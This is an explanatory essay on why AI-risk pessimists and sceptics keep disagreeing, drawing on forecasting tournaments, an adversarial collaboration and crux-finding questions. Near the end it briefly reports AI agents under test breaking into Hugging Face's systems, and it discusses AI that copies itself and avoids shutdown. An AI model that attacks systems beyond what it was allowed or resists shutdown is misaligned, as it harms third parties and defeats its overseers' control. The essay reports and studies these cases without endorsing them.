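The theorem depends on common priors. Suppose Bob had always thought 3 twice as likely as any other number. After the same conversation, he would know that the number is 1, 2 or 3, but he would give 3 a probability of 1/2, while Ann would still give it 1/3. They would have nothing left to learn from each other, so they could disagree forever.

Pessimists and critics clearly start from different places, but Cowen and Hanson think this excuses their disagreement less than it seems to. Nobody is born with detailed opinions about politics or machines, because human DNA doesn't have room for them. But people may be born with a tendency to think they reason better than others. That belief, combined with whatever happened to influence each person's first impression of a subject, could produce any number of disagreements.

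Most people object when they notice somebody else overrating themselves. Cowen and Hanson mention a survey in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field. They conclude that most disagreements are "dishonest" in the sense that people break a rule they apply to everyone else, usually without realising it. They don't mean that people lie about what they believe.

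The evidence for this serious charge is thin. Cowen and Hanson rely on common observations about how people argue, and admit that some may be wrong. They don't measure how much of any particular disagreement comes from self-flattery. Someone who expects slow change isn't claiming to be cleverer than someone who expects sudden change, but each still has to explain why they trust their own starting point after learning that an equally able person started elsewhere.

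An experiment by the economists Andreoni and Mylovanov gives the charge some support. In *Diverging Opinions* (2012), they found that disagreements persisted even when everyone knew about them. Their subjects used information well when they received it directly, but gave too little weight to information they had to infer from other people's choices. They seem to have been too sceptical of one another's judgment.

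### What a hundred opinions are worth

In Aumann's theorem an opinion matters because it summarises what someone knows, so a copied opinion adds nothing. Most real groups are somewhere between independent judges and echoes, and statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose *n* people estimate something equally well, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. Averaging their estimates is then as good as averaging this many independent ones:

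independent opinions = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.2, ten people count as about 3.6 independent ones, a hundred count as about 4.8, and even a million count as fewer than five. This reduction applies to pessimists who learned about AI from the same few writers, and equally to a hundred unworried forecasters who share the same training and habits.

Cowen and Hanson argue that a person who wants the truth should average over many ways of thinking, so the opinion of someone who thinks differently is especially valuable. Neither side seems to follow this advice. It implies that a pessimist should care more about what an unconvinced economist thinks than about the agreement of one more friend from the same reading group.

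### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions about politics and economics, and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams.

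The Institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on long-run questions it rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, and it also gave prizes for well-explained forecasts. The obvious weakness of the first incentive is that a person can correctly guess what others think about extinction when all of them are wrong.

The medians below are for AI alone and come from footnotes to the Institute's later report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

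| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had been careful Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. Participants would have had little reason to avoid doing so, because nobody will hold them to account in 2100 for a mistaken forecast made in 2022.

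They support this explanation by noting that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first observation is weak evidence of bias, since anyone who expects AI to become dangerous around 2050 would also make ordinary forecasts for 2025. The second is stronger evidence, since people who mostly talk to others who share their fears would be likely to make that mistake.

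The superforecasters didn't change their views much either, and Karger and colleagues' general explanation applies to them too. Someone who expects the world to cope with AI can look for confirmation of that view as easily as a pessimist can.

Pessimists had another explanation. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about extinction, and that even a smart person couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant, Peter McCluskey, had spent so long on LessWrong that he had almost forgotten smart people could think AI was mostly hype, and he arrived unprepared to argue with them. Another participant complained that his team's discussions had petered out.

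### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In response to these complaints, the Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with far fewer people and a single subject. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics" who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent in the tournament, and 11 "concerned" participants whom they expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10 per cent. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested many of the concerned group.

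Over eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group, where they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

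| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Who they were | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 AI safety or other AI-knowledgeable researchers |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median risk, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean risk, before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean risk, after | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried. Five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, excluding one who had made a typing error at the start. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one.

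The reasons people gave suggest that little of this modest shift towards the sceptics came from the debate. Three of the six said they had been encouraged by how governments and the public were reacting to AI shortly after the release of GPT-4. One gave no reason. Another had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive. The sixth cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, the only reason that could easily have come from the debate.

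The takeover answer shows how much depends on definitions. The study's definition covered only extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years. Carlsmith would call a world in which AI rules over billions of people a catastrophe, but it wouldn't count here. However, a looser definition didn't come close to removing the disagreement. When the Institute asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the median answer was 32 per cent among the concerned and 1 per cent among the sceptics.

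### Did they understand each other?

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and found that each group could describe the other's case well. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is very hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The sceptics could explain instrumental convergence and why competition might make companies careless. One sceptic, whom the report calls Blake, wrote his summary in the voice of an annoyed opponent, complaining of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

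No one independent graded these summaries, and some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them. Being able to list an argument is also a fairly low standard of understanding. But the participants understood one another much better than LeCun and Russell did on Facebook, and this brought them hardly any closer to agreement.

This is evidence against pessimists who think their critics would change their minds if they studied the argument. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, read material chosen by the other side, and ended up at 0.12 per cent. But the Institute picked them because they had held out through the earlier tournament, so they were probably harder to persuade than most people. Many of the AI researchers Gates interviewed had never heard of alignment, and about half of those interviewed reported that a single conversation had a lasting effect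 on their beliefs. The arguments may persuade a good share of people who hear them for the first time, but have very little effect on those who have already rejected them.

Researchers in other fields don't usually convert one another in such projects either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. Participants had often learned when each theory holds. That is harder to learn about extinction, because nobody can run the experiment under different conditions.

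### The search for a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how worried they would be if it happened.

A good crux has to be both informative and reasonably likely. For example, a worried person with a p(doom) of 25 per cent might think that an event with a 20 per cent chance of happening would reduce her figure to 6.2 per cent. If the event doesn't happen, her figure must rise to about 29.7 per cent, because the two possible results, weighted by probability, have to average 25. For half of the concerned group, the best question in the study was at least about this useful.

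These are the median answers to six of the questions. The groups started from 25 and 0.1 per cent.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI able to copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
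| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| A theoretical solution to alignment convinces most experts | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The best question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If leading alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned participants would too, but the median sceptic's view wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, of the events they tested, this one was expected to push the two sides furthest apart.

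So the participants did treat opinions as evidence, as Aumann's theorem requires, but mostly the opinions of their own side. This makes some sense, because a change of mind by someone whose judgment you trust suggests that they have learned something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is a likelier explanation than conformity. But each group would wait to hear from people it trusts, and if those people share a blind spot, even a hundred of them agreeing won't reveal it.

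Hanson mainly recommends watching the economy, but the median participant in both groups wouldn't change their estimate of the risk at all if US growth reached 4 per cent. Many didn't think growth had much to do with the risk, and some pointed out that America had grown that fast in the late 1990s without AI. For the concerned group, the most informative question was whether annual growth would exceed 15 per cent before 2070, but that question couldn't help settle anything by 2030.

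The first question in the table, which names ARC Evals (now METR), was the best for bringing the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with Blake, who started at 0.2 per cent, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who started at 22.9 per cent. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Blake would rise to 0.22 per cent and Yael to 30.5, widening the gap. If they didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4 per cent. Averaged over both possibilities, the gap of 22.7 percentage points would shrink by about one percentage point.

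That is the strongest result from two months of looking for common ground. Most of the expected agreement comes from the case where no dangerous AI appears by 2030, which would make Yael slightly less worried.

Some of this follows from arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can expect at most a 10 per cent chance of learning something that would raise his estimate to 1 per cent. If he thought the chance was 20 per cent, that possibility alone would contribute 0.2 per cent, twice his whole estimate. Anybody who is very sure of something must therefore expect to stay sure, whether or not he is right.

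### Which explanations survived

Rosenberg and colleagues set out four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the idea that participants disagreed because they hadn't engaged with or understood each other. They also concluded that different expectations about the years before 2030 explained little, since learning the answer to even the best single question would remove only about 5 to 10 per cent of the disagreement. Participants didn't forecast what they would think if several surprising things happened together, so a run of surprises might reduce the disagreement by more.

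The third explanation, that the two groups had different long-run expectations, did much better. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

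When the Institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or widespread misery, the gap almost closed, with medians of 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Some of this agreement may mean little, since nobody has a track record of forecasting over a thousand years. But a sceptic who expects AI to take over around 2450, and sees a fair chance that it will go badly, has a good deal in common with Hanson, who expects artificial descendants to replace us eventually.

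Rosenberg and colleagues also found support for the last explanation, that the two groups see the world differently in general. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned thought about what happened to large animals when humans arrived. The concerned group was also readier to trust an argument with many theoretical steps, as Russell was in his exchange with LeCun. In the earlier tournament, according to Longterm Wiki, people who gave high estimates of the danger from AI tended to do the same for nuclear and biological dangers, which suggests that their estimates reflected something broader than a view about neural networks.

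The study had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose partly because they were pleasant to argue with. Its medians could easily have been different with another 22. But if pessimists and critics disagreed only because they hadn't engaged with each other enough, even a small group should have changed their views more than these participants did.

### Who was right about the near future?

People who disagree about 2100 can at least compare their forecasts for 2025. In the tournament, the median expert expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

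The Institute reviewed the tournament's near-term forecasts that September. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the superforecasters had given the AI results that occurred a probability of only 9.7 per cent. In the Institute's own figures, the experts had given the same results 24.6 per cent on average. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Over all the near-term questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and disease, the Institute found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

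The experts' accuracy about how fast AI improves doesn't show that they are right about extinction. It supports the first premise of the pessimists' argument, but has little bearing on whether AI will have dangerous goals or whether people could stop it. The sceptics in the 2023 study already expected very capable AI by 2100 and still put the risk at about 0.1 per cent. The superforecasters' reputation doesn't settle the matter either, because they earned it on questions that usually resolved within a year or two, and nobody knows how much of their skill carries over to forecasts eighty years ahead.

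The mistakes do weaken one of the sceptics' reasons, that 2100 is too soon for a terrible outcome. Suppose a sceptic in 2023 had spread a 30 per cent chance of such an outcome evenly over the next thousand years. The chance of it happening before 2100 would be about 2.3 per cent, or about 9 per cent if the same events happened four times as fast. A sceptic who relied mainly on 2100 being too soon should therefore have become noticeably more worried since 2022, while one who relied on the difficulty of killing everybody has less reason to change.

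Experts and superforecasters now seem to agree on when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed both groups in April and May and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

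The people surveyed aren't the same as in 2022, so the survey can't show that anyone changed their mind. It does show that superforecasters can expect AGI slightly earlier than experts do. If the two groups still disagree about extinction, it must be mostly because they expect different things to happen after AGI arrives.

### Agreeing without agreeing on the risk

In November 2025 five people from opposite sides tried a different approach, and published a list of things they all believed. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped to write *AI 2027*, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*. Their essay in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, covers both forecasts and policy. They agreed that:

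- AI will be at least as important as the internet.
- AI systems will soon reach the top scores on most existing tests, but may still fail at mundane tasks.
- AI able to do everything people can may not arrive this decade, but if it did arrive soon, it would *not* be a normal technology.
- Nobody has solved alignment, and AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems.
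- Companies should be more open about what they are building, and governments should become better at following it.
- It would be bad if one company secretly used AI to improve AI at explosive speed, and governments should look out for this.

The two sides did not resolve their main dispute, which was over how quickly AI would change the world. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expected AI to transform it within about a decade, and thought progress would accelerate sharply once AI automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's effects to build up over a much longer period, as electricity's did.

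Some of the points are easy to agree on because they are conditional. A person who thinks very powerful AI is decades away can agree, without changing their view, that it would be extraordinary if it came next year. But two people can support the same inspection of AI laboratories without agreeing on whether the risk is 1 or 25 per cent. One sceptic in the 2023 study made this point about an AI disaster that kills 60 per cent of humanity. He thought both probabilities were "too damn high" and warranted the same response.

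That is convincing for cheap measures such as reporting rules. It is much less convincing for a worldwide halt to AI development, which would be enormously expensive if AI turned out to be harmless and beneficial. Somebody who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent could reasonably oppose a halt that somebody at 20 per cent thinks is obviously necessary, so they can't avoid their disagreement about probabilities when deciding whether to support one.

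### Can events do what arguments didn't?

The sceptics in the 2023 study said that real demonstrations would worry them more than theory. By 2026, more such evidence was available. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the following month and found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

A researcher would have to compare answers to the same question from before and after the attack, ideally from the same people, to learn whether it changed minds about extinction. The Institute's 2026 survey ended two months before the attack, and the surveys by Field, Gates and AI Impacts are older still, so none of them includes answers from after it. No matter how many people say the attack proved them right, the effect of the 2026 incidents on opinion is unknown until somebody makes that comparison.

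The only direct evidence from these studies is from 2023, when three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, reassured that politicians and the public had started to take AI seriously. An alarming incident could also lower estimates if it led to better safeguards. Several people in the concerned group thought that finding dangerous abilities by 2030 would be mildly good news, because it would mean that the tests were working.

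People may also disagree about what happened. Rosenberg and colleagues note that someone who already thinks AI is dangerous will hear "an AI system resisted being shut down" and imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic will imagine a technicality. One sceptic, called James in the report, explained in advance why he might not be alarmed if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. The AI might have these abilities "only barely", it might have no tendency to hurt anybody, and the discovery would probably make people more careful.

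Even sceptics who accepted such a finding at face value didn't expect to become pessimists. Their median estimate would rise tenfold, to 1 per cent, while the concerned group's median would still be 25 per cent.
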